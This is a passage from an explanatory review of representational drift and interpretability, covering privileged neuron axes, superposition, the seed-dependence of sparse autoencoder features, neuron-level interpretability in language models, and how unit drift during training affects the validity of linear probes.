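Suppose two similar tones each activate 20 of 100 neurons, and 10 neurons respond to both. If random changes in synapses reassigned the responses without regard to the tones, the overlap would drift towards the 4 neurons expected by chance (20 × 20/100). Eppler and colleagues propose that this is prevented by statistical learning, the automatic and often unconscious way in which people and animals pick up regularities. Infants, for example, learn where words begin from which syllables tend to follow one another. Researchers usually use statistical learning to explain how a brain adapts to something new. Eppler and colleagues suggest that it also continues in a familiar environment, where the Hebbian changes it causes keep restoring the overlaps that random changes erode.

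Some findings fit this proposal. In a model of the auditory cortex, only a balance of Hebbian and random synaptic changes reproduced how signal and noise correlations evolved over time. In a separate experiment, the similarity structure could recover after researchers destroyed selected neurons, which suggests that some process restores it. A direct test would be to change the regularities in an animal's environment and check whether the similarities change accordingly. The goggles experiment by Bauer and colleagues came close, but it measured the preferences of single neurons.

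Random synapses could also preserve similarities without learning. Suppose a neuron's response is a weighted sum of its inputs, with random weights that average zero. The expected product of its responses to two tones is then proportional to the similarity of the inputs those tones evoke. New random weights would leave the similarities in a large population almost unchanged, as long as the inputs stayed the same. But only similarities already present in the inputs, such as those between neighbouring frequencies, would survive. A similarity that the area itself had learned, perhaps between two unrelated tones that always occur together, would disappear. Learned similarities are therefore the better test of the proposal.

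### The case for single neurons

Tuning determines geometry, since we can compute every distance from the tuning curves and the noise. The reverse is not true, as Monday's and Friday's neurons show. According to Kriegeskorte and Wei, geometry doesn't show whether the information is concentrated in a few selective neurons or spread over many. They argue that this makes no difference to an ideal reader with access to the whole population, provided that the noise is equally strong in all directions and for all stimuli, or can be transformed to make it so. This leaves open whether it makes a difference to a brain.

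If only geometry mattered, there would be no reason for different brains to divide information among their neurons in the same way. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a way to test whether they do, even when the populations differ in size. One-to-one matching can't pair two neurons with three, so soft matching gives each of the two a weight of 1/2 and each of the three a weight of 1/3, then splits the weight of each neuron in the smaller population among partners in the larger one. The method finds the split with the highest weighted average correlation between tuning curves.

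The constraint on weights prevents a large population from matching everything. Suppose X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, and Z's six neurons are copies of those in X and Y. If each neuron in X and Y were matched to the most similar neuron in Z, both populations would match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each of them a score of 0.5 with Z, because each lacks counterparts for half of Z's neurons.

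Khosla and Williams report that the tuning of individual units is preserved above chance in deep layers of artificial and biological networks. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extend the finding to several brain systems. The axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. An arbitrary rotation would destroy this agreement without affecting CKA. But agreement above chance can be weak, so the result doesn't mean most neurons have close counterparts.

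Energy is one reason some axes might be better than others. Suppose a picture can contain a face, a tool, both or neither, with all four cases equally common. If one neuron fires 10 spikes for a face and another fires 10 for a tool, the four kinds of picture evoke (10, 0), (0, 10), (10, 10) and (0, 0), an average of 10 spikes per picture. Rotating this square by 45 degrees leaves every distance the same. But firing rates can't be negative, so the lowest possible rates become (14.1, 7.1), (0, 7.1), (7.1, 14.1) and (7.1, 0). The average rises to 14.1 spikes, 41 per cent more for the same information, and each neuron must also reach a higher maximum rate.

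Another reason is that the choice of axes affects wiring. A downstream cell that responds to faces needs a synapse from only one neuron with the original axes, but needs synapses from both with the rotated axes, and might need hundreds in a larger population. Khosla and colleagues found that the axes used by brains and artificial networks reduce both the number of active neurons and the amount of downstream wiring needed, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

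Artificial networks don't spend energy on spikes, but many of them apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common one replaces negative values with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn afterwards gives (0, 1). Doing the quarter turn first gives (1, 1). Because the order matters, the network's own units are not interchangeable with rotated ones. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* proposes constraints like this as a possible reason for privileged axes. It argues that biological importance can't be the whole explanation for neurons selective to faces or food, because networks with no information about that importance also develop class-selective units.

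### The population reply

A defender of the population view can accept all this and answer that cost is separate from what the network computes. In the theories of wide networks that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues review, neurons are statistically interchangeable. Rotating the code in each layer leaves the similarity matrices unchanged, so the single-neuron code can be completely reorganised without affecting behaviour. However, predicting performance during learning also requires the network's current errors and a second set of matrices that compare the gradients, the signals for how each unit should change. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues accept that the details these theories leave out may matter for biological mechanisms.

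How well the reply works depends on the question. Geometry and noise are enough to work out how well a freely fitted readout could distinguish two stimuli, but not to predict what happens when a particular cell dies, how many synapses a reader needs, or whether an old readout still works. CKA, RSA and Procrustes are therefore poor evidence in the argument about single neurons, because they would give the same score whether or not the neurons' axes mattered.

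Comparisons between models and brains have the same weakness. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes the concern that linear regression is flexible enough to fit the wrong mechanism as well as the right one. This concern has led some researchers to prefer stricter methods such as soft matching. Khosla and colleagues report that measures of axis alignment can distinguish models that have nearly the same standard scores.

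A population could keep its privileged axes while individual neurons drift, if the neurons exchange roles and the set of tuning curves stays the same. This would preserve the savings in spikes and wiring. To test for it, researchers could score how similar the tuning is on two days, first neuron by neuron, then after matching each neuron to the one with the most similar tuning. If the first score is low and the second is high, neurons have exchanged roles. If both are low while the distances are unchanged, the code has rotated away from its old axes, as in the Monday and Friday example, where both scores are 0.59. With thousands of neurons and few stimuli, good matches also occur by chance, so the second score needs a baseline from randomly rotated data. The orthogonal map that Peters and colleagues fitted can't distinguish the two cases, because an exchange of roles is also an orthogonal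 transformation.

### Agreement hidden by superposition

Two networks can also contain the same features and still get a low score, if they store the features in superposition and arrange them differently. Suppose both networks use two units to store four features, of which only one is present at a time:

| Feature | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
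| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In both networks, a readout along a feature's own direction gives 1 when that feature is present and 0 or −1 otherwise, so a threshold recovers all four features. But feature 1 lies opposite feature 2 in the first network and opposite feature 3 in the second. The distances between features correlate at −0.5 across the networks, CKA is 0.5, and a linear regression from one network to the other explains half the variance.

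*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) tested a remedy by training sparse autoencoders on toy models and comparing the learned features instead of the units. This typically raised the alignment scores. Linear regression scores also rose between vision networks, and between vision networks and brains. In the example above, an autoencoder that recovered the four features would give each network four separate signals, which would match one to one between the networks.

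Rotation-invariant measures have the same problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas for RSA, linear CKA and linear regression on raw activity, and in each one the score depends on the overlaps between the directions that store the features as well as on the features themselves. If a drifting code kept the same features but their directions came to overlap differently, an analyst would see the geometry change.

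The score may rise after this treatment only because the regression has more predictors, since a sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the network has units. The gain should therefore hold on new stimuli and exceed the gain from an equally large set of random features. The treatment also works only if the autoencoders recover the same features from both networks.

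## Find reproducible features in an artificial network

Two researchers may find different features in the same artificial network, even with its weights frozen, because the most popular method for finding features starts from random numbers. This disagreement is the noise floor for comparing features between networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Let h be the activity vector at one layer of a language model for one token. The encoder gives every direction in the dictionary an activation,

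z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

and the decoder adds up the directions in those proportions to rebuild the activity:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec holds one direction, and a direction together with its activation is a feature. The function σ sets most activations to zero. In a ReLU autoencoder it removes negative values, and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ,

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activity accurately while keeping the total activation low. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty.

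Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activity (2, 2) can be written as 2 times the first plus 2 times the second, for a total activation of 4, or as 2.83 times the third alone. Both options rebuild the activity perfectly, but the penalty is smaller for the single feature.

The method became popular because many neurons were hard to label. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition is the cause, a dictionary with many more directions than the network has units might separate the features. In an early test on a small language model, a blinded evaluator found the learned features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model this way and check, for instance, that it would never lie. That hope assumes there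 is one correct way to divide the activity into features. If there is, separate training runs should find the same ones.

### Different features from the same activity

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained autoencoders on the same activity in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Since the features come in no particular order, they matched them between runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. This similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction were both matched to the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

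Two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained in separate runs on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. The overlap was 42 per cent for dictionaries of 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Comparing more runs revealed more matches, but slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared one Pythia dictionary with eight others, about 35 per cent of its features had no counterpart in any of them. Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

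Some unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the feature would be active. The feature's cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the second run was only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would probably not have found this feature.

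### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained enough autoencoders to measure reproducibility feature by feature. They used 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 after layer 7. (The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.) Each activity vector had 768 entries, each dictionary had 16,384 directions, and 64 features could be active at once. For each feature in one run, they counted the other runs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

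p̂ = number of runs with a match / 95.

This estimates the probability that the feature will reappear. Matches at this threshold are very unlikely to occur by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction would typically have a cosine of around 0.15 with it.

On average, a feature from one run had about a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another, far higher than Paulo and Belrose found. The dictionaries were smaller, which tends to increase overlap, and the matching rule ignored the encoder weights. The model and layer also differed, so neither figure is a general property of sparse autoencoders.

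Most features had a probability near 0 or 1. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

| | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary | 8 to 10% | 45 to 52% |
| Average share of tokens on which a feature is active | 0.18% | 0.44% |
| Explanations that contain "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
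| Explanations that contain "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", while a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given some labelled examples, GPT-5 could sort explanations of the features into stable and unstable groups with 88 per cent accuracy.

To test how much the unstable features matter, the researchers removed random features from the autoencoder's output, taking out four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. Even so, removing unstable features barely reduced the share of variance in GPT-2's activity that the autoencoder explained, whereas removing stable features reduced it substantially. The researchers found the same pattern when they put the rebuilt activity back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the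 next token. Both measures average over ordinary text, so they could miss an unstable feature that matters a great deal in a few sentences.

With longer training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

### The same plane, described twice

A feature can fail to reappear even if the second run has captured everything it represented. Suppose part of the network's activity varies in a plane, and the first autoencoder describes that plane with three directions 120 degrees apart:

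a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Activations can't be negative, but these three directions are still enough to reach every point in the plane, with at most two of them active. The second autoencoder learns the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees:

b₁ = (0.5, 0.87), b₂ = (−1, 0), b₃ = (0.5, −0.87).

These also reach every point in the plane. The point (1, 0), for example, is a₁ alone in the first dictionary and b₁ + b₃ in the second. But the closest direction to a₁ in the second dictionary is 60 degrees away, a cosine of 0.5. No feature in the first run has a match at the 0.7 threshold, although the two sets of directions span the same plane.

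If the activity is spread evenly around the plane, both dictionaries are equally good, and which one the autoencoder learns depends on its starting weights. If the activity is concentrated along a₁, a₂ and a₃, the penalty in a ReLU autoencoder favours the first dictionary, because it represents a₁ with a total activation of 1, while the second needs b₁ + b₃, a total of 2. For a TopK autoencoder that is allowed two features, the dictionaries are still equally good, because both rebuild the activity perfectly. This may be one reason TopK features depend more on the seed.

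To compare subspaces in the real dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues took the r main directions among the unstable features of run A, with P_A the projection onto them, and computed

‖P_A X_B‖² / ‖X_B‖²,

where X_B holds the unstable features of run B. This is the share of run B's directions that lies in run A's subspace. In the example with r = 2 it is 100 per cent, while a random plane in 768 dimensions would capture about 0.3 per cent. On GPT-2, the main directions from one run described the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise the unstable directions in one run also worked almost as well on another.

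The shared subspace is large, however. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupy about 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. A random subspace of 500 dimensions would capture 65 per cent of any set of directions on average, so the agreement is informative mainly when r is small.

A simulation shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features. It used 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Each activity vector was the sum of eight features. Across training runs, the 80 features outside the plane reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was much more reproducible than expected by chance.

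In this simulation, the 20 features in the plane were real, but the autoencoders didn't find them individually. A further analysis that relied on knowing how many there were recovered some of them. A reproducible subspace can therefore still contain particular directions worth finding. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that the simulation can't show that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

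### Making the dictionary more stable

The simplest remedy is to use a ReLU autoencoder. On GPT-2, with about 62 features active at a time, only 0.3 per cent of its features were unstable. But it explained less of the variance in the activity, 83.3 per cent compared with 89.2 per cent for the TopK version with 64 active features.

Pooling features from several runs avoids most of this loss. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from many autoencoders, dropped near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on two standard tests of feature quality and slightly worse on two others. The further training also made some features less reproducible, which suggests that less reproducible directions help to reconstruct the activity.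 The method requires training all the source autoencoders first.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, changed how a single autoencoder learns. An ordinary SAE can learn encoder weights for a feature that have little to do with its decoder direction. Aligned training requires

w_enc · w_dec = 1

for every feature, so when a feature's own direction is present at strength 1, the encoder's weighted sum is also 1, before the bias. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, features from different seeds were more alike throughout training, and the method nearly eliminated features that never activate. It can't remove every ambiguity, though. In the plane above, both sets of three directions satisfy the constraint if the encoder weights equal the decoder directions.

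Archetypal autoencoders restrict the directions differently, by tying them to typical examples from the training data. Their reported stability is disputed. Brzozowski and Chung say they showed in a separate paper that it came from starting every run with the same cluster centres, which the k-means method had found in the data. Such runs can agree even if the constraint has no effect. Brzozowski and Chung developed a competing method, but their criticism is easy to test by computing new cluster centres for each run.

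Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed. An earlier success in matching features between layers of Gemma 2 may therefore have depended on the shared seed.

### Plausible features from a random network

A feature with a convincing explanation may still have nothing to do with what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature.

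In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, explanations for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained network. The gap was wider in small models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared. With consistent input vectors, even a random network responds differently to different words. An autoencoder can therefore find features for single words, and these are very easy to explain.

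To distinguish trained networks from their random copies, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, as we'd expect if features become more abstract, but stayed low in the random copies.

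Reproducibility also distinguished trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of matching thresholds, even though explanations could still score highly. A random network is therefore a useful control for both reproducibility and explanation scores. In a trained network, a feature for a single word may be reproducible only because the word has a distinctive input vector, so the entropy is worth checking too.

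### The case for using the neurons

Neurons don't have the seed problem, since everyone who opens the same network finds the same ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that the view of neurons as unreadable was largely a misreading. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped establish that view, but he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to V-shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

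Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related features during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He attributes the rest mainly to poor tools and old architectures. When he retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, but the same size and data, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99 to 100 per cent.

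For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and says the numbers depend on how analysts treat weak activations and what they count as one thing.

That dependence makes progress hard to measure. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret 1.7 per cent of neurons, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer one. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the same network behind the 1.7 per cent figure, so the tools or the standard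 must have changed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the standard for a single meaning is too loose, and worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neuron descriptions more directly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, because a vague description such as "cooking" would do well even if the neuron responded only to French sauces. In a stronger test, the researchers switched neurons off, then replaced their strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

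Weak activations may matter less than Nanda feared. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the model's selected expert blocks to zero, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. But this result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026), uses the same loss limit to compare 23 models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons per token and the largest 21.5 per cent. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons, so it has more active neurons to explain on every token.

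A neuron with mixed inputs can also have a consistent effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a password cracker called John the Ripper and the authorship of one of the Gospels. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. However, they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so an interpretable neuron is seldom the whole mechanism.

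These results concern the hidden units of feedforward layers, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. The residual stream has no such units, so it still needs another description even if feedforward neurons are good units of analysis. Those neurons also may not correspond between two networks trained from different starting weights.

### Choosing a neuron, a feature or a subspace

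Neurons are a good starting point for a question about one fixed network because they need no training or labels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron is suitable if a short description predicts its activity on new text, including text that resembles its usual triggers but shouldn't activate it.

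If no single neuron is suitable, or the activity comes from the residual stream, researchers can train several autoencoders with independent starting weights and use a feature that reappears across them. Five matches in five comparisons show with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of reappearance is above 0.55. Showing that it is above 0.95 would take 59 matches in 59 comparisons. The feature should also have no equivalent in a random network of the same design.

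If a group of features doesn't reappear but its span does, it is better to use the subspace than to name the individual directions. This is useful only if the group is small, since 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions are too many to interpret or remove as one unit. In the plane above, an engineer who wants to delete what the three features carry has to remove both dimensions. Removing only the direction a₁ would leave everything perpendicular to it, including most of b₁ and b₃.

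## Keep readouts valid while a model is trained or updated

A network's weights change during training, and they can change again when developers compress a released model or fine-tune it (train it further on narrower data). A probe fitted before such a change is then applied to what is, strictly speaking, a different network. How accurate it remains depends on how the units have changed.

### Python constructs in a code model

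The most detailed study of individual units during training is Wilam's (2026) *Representational drift in a code model*, which examined OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. Wilam followed 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop and the function "len", through 35 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was constant throughout.

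Wilam looked for units that respond to a construct rather than just to the word. A unit's score is its average activity when "for" opens a loop, minus its average activity when "for" appears in a comment, a string or a name, both relative to the unit's ordinary variability. The 5 per cent of units with the highest scores (7,373 units) are the construct's carriers.

Wilam measured the noise floor by generating the prompts twice, with the same core pieces of code in different surroundings. At any one checkpoint, the carrier sets from the two versions overlapped by about 84 per cent, so about 16 per cent of the carriers differ without any further training. If 46 per cent differ between two checkpoints, the change beyond the noise floor is about 30 percentage points.

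For 16 of the constructs, the grammar determines or narrows down the next token at certain points, as when a colon must follow "for x in y". The loss at these points stopped falling within the first 4 per cent of training. After that, it stayed flat in 20 of 24 series of measurements and rose in the other four.

Meanwhile the model came to depend more on its current carriers. Removing them raised the loss at these points more than removing a random set of the same size did, by a median of 0.06 nats at the first checkpoint, 0.25 after 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end. An increase of 0.40 nats means the model gives the right token about a third less probability. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 16 constructs, and the interval for the last figure runs from 0.10 to 0.70.

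The carriers themselves never settled, and all 169 constructs were still changing at the last checkpoint. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, the change beyond the noise floor fell from 40 percentage points after 84 billion tokens to 30 near the end of training, still almost twice the noise floor. Wilam added artificial settling to the real data to test whether the method could detect it. The method detected about 99 per cent of abrupt settlings at every point in training tested, but no gradual ones at 1 trillion tokens or later.

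By the end of training, only 14 per cent of the units that were carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers. Removing the earlier set did 0.28 nats less damage than removing the final set, and Wilam couldn't distinguish its effect from that of removing random units. Yet a linear probe identified the constructs with a median accuracy of at least 0.998 at all three checkpoints where Wilam tried it. As in the mouse parietal cortex, the information stayed readable while the units that carried it changed. But high accuracy at each checkpoint doesn't show that one frozen probe would have worked at all of them.

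After 57 per cent of departures from a carrier set, the unit returned at a later checkpoint. Only 17 per cent of matched units that were outside the set at the same moment later entered it. The set as a whole never reassembled. Each construct seems to have a lasting pool of units that can carry it, and training keeps changing which of them do.

These results come from one model, one training run and synthetic Python, and the record begins after the carriers had formed. An error in the analysis also nearly reversed the conclusion for twelve constructs. They first seemed to settle near the end because the last checkpoints have only close neighbours, and carriers differ less over shorter gaps. Wilam then accepted a settling date only if comparisons at two spacings agreed on it and two more checkpoints followed it, and none of the twelve passed.

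### Units and features that persist

Other studies of training find much more stability, mostly because they measure something else. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently activate on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tracked such neurons in five models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps and found that more than 80 per cent were still universal at later checkpoints.

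This test covers only the roughly 5 per cent of neurons that have matches across separate training runs, and these may well be the most stable. It also compares each neuron with neurons in another model, not with its own earlier activity. A neuron that changed its response would still count as persistent if the other model contained a match for the new response. By contrast, a carrier drops out of Wilam's set as soon as enough other units rank above it. About a third of the turnover came from units close to the cut-off, but no construct settled under stricter cut-offs either.

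The timing of the first checkpoint probably matters more than the spacing between checkpoints. Checkpoints 100,000 steps apart miss units that leave and return in between, and in OpenCoder the median absence was 10,000 steps. But longer gaps also give units more time to leave for good, so wide spacing alone would make a set of units look less stable. Nandan and colleagues' first checkpoint was a quarter of the way through training, whereas OpenCoder's carriers changed fastest in the first 4 per cent.

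*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces how Pythia models make a verb agree with its subject. In the final 1-billion-parameter model, ten neurons at the subject pass on whether it is singular or plural to one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), and eight later neurons control the choice of verb. The circuit started out diffuse and generally became sparser during training. According to Wilam's account, accuracy settled by step 2,000. After that, the attention heads involved kept changing, while the number of neurons fell from 555 to a few dozen, which then largely persisted. A few dozen neurons chosen for their effect on one decision can therefore be stable even if a set of 7,373 chosen for their responses isn't.

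Features can persist when no unit does. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several networks or checkpoints together. For two checkpoints with activity h₁ and h₂ on the same text, it computes

z = σ(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + b), ĥ₁ = D₁z + b₁, ĥ₂ = D₂z + b₂.

The crosscoder gives each feature a single activation in z but a separate direction for each checkpoint, in D₁ and D₂. Suppose a feature's direction is (1, 0) at the first checkpoint and (0, 1) at the second. The crosscoder shows one feature present at both checkpoints, while an analyst who lists the units that carry it finds entirely different units at each.

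*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports training crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints. Low-level features, such as one for the word ending "-ans", faded over time, while features for higher-level grammar emerged and had strengthened by 286 billion tokens. These results don't conflict with Wilam's, because the method allows a feature's direction to move. Crosscoders did slightly worse on checkpoints further apart in training. More of their features never activated, and replacing the real activity with their reconstructions raised the model's loss by about 0.35, compared with less than 0.2 in most other cases. As with other sparse autoencoders, it is also worth checking that a feature reappears with a different random seed.

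### Why units move when the loss doesn't

A network can usually compute the same function with many different sets of weights. Suppose one hidden unit multiplies its input by w₁, the output multiplies the result by w₂, and the network should return its input unchanged. Any weights with w₁w₂ = 1 give zero loss, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but the hidden unit's response to an input of 1 is 1, 2 or 0.5 respectively.

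Training estimates the direction of each step from a small batch of examples, so every step contains some noise. Noise that pushes the weights off the curve w₁w₂ = 1 raises the loss, and later steps push them back. Nothing corrects movement along the curve, so it accumulates. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) worked this out for a linear network, showing that the weights fluctuate within limits off the curve (in general, a many-dimensional surface) and diffuse along it. The paper also showed that the response to a stimulus drifts more slowly if that stimulus appears more often, as experiments on the olfactory cortex had found.

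We can test this theory by changing the learning rate η. If each step is random and proportional to η, the weights move a distance of about η√t in t steps, so the time to reach a given distance is proportional to 1/η². If the steps all point in the same direction, the weights move about ηt, and the time is proportional to 1/η. Halving the learning rate should therefore quadruple the time a random change takes and double the time a directed change takes.

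Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, found both patterns in one experiment. They trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several equivalent forms, then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of these forms. The models soon stopped producing the missing forms, after a time proportional to 1/η. But they continued to represent a missing form almost the same way as its permitted equivalents for orders of magnitude longer, until this similarity broke down after a time proportional to 1/η². Penalising movement away from the original weights delayed or prevented the breakdown. This is good evidence that accumulated noise can erode a representation, at least in small models. The two timescales also appeared in a bilingual model fine-tuned on one language.

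The kind of noise present during learning affects which units change. Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, compared drift in the visual cortex of mice with drift in image-recognition networks that kept learning under several kinds of noise. In the mice, activity drifted mostly along directions in which responses to the same stimulus already varied, and the most active neurons tended to become less active. Of the kinds of noise tested, only dropout, which randomly switches off units or weights, reproduced this pattern. Another mechanism could produce the same pattern, so the resemblance doesn't show that the brain uses something like dropout.

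Wilam's data fit some of what free diffusion predicts, but contradict the rest:

| If noise moved the weights freely | In OpenCoder |
|---|---|
| Carriers would keep changing after the loss levelled off | They did |
| They would change at a steady speed while the learning rate was constant | They slowed down |
| Carriers of common constructs would change more slowly | Frequency made no detectable difference |
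| Weights would travel as far as independent steps would take them | Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps they travelled 65 per cent as far early in training and 30 per cent late |
| The speed would follow the learning rate | Unknown, because the rate and the training data changed at the same moment |

Noise can therefore explain why the carriers kept moving, but not why they slowed down. Wilam also considered whether newly learned constructs push out the carriers of older ones and found only weak support. The best-fitting explanation is that many sets of units can do the same job, and noise moves the model among them within a region that gradually shrinks. This would explain the returning units and the limited movement of the weights. Because Wilam arrived at this explanation after seeing the data, it needs a new test. Wilam suggests training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant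 learning rate and once with a falling one.

### Three ways for a probe to fail

Suppose a probe on two units has the weights (1, 0) and flags a prompt as harmful if the score is above 1. Before an update, benign prompts evoke activity around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (2, 0). The update could cause three different problems:

| What changed | Benign prompts now | Harmful prompts now | Old probe | Refitted probe |
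|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position relative to the threshold | (0.8, 0) | (2.8, 0) | Ranks prompts correctly but flags many benign ones | Works |
| Direction | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | At chance | Works, with weights (0, 1) |
| Information | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | At chance | At chance |

To distinguish these problems, engineers need to measure the old probe's AUC and false-positive rate. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. It is 0.5 at chance and doesn't depend on the threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the old threshold flags. If the AUC has dropped, refitting the probe shows whether the direction changed or the information was lost.

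Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared frozen and refitted probes while a language model learned to code by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs). The probes decoded which task the prompt had assigned to a given name. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe and to 0.792 for probes refitted at each checkpoint, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss may mean that the information disappeared or that it took a form a linear probe can't decode, and Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their comparison doesn't settle which. In another of their measurements during the same kind of training, the refitted probes showed no clear trend.

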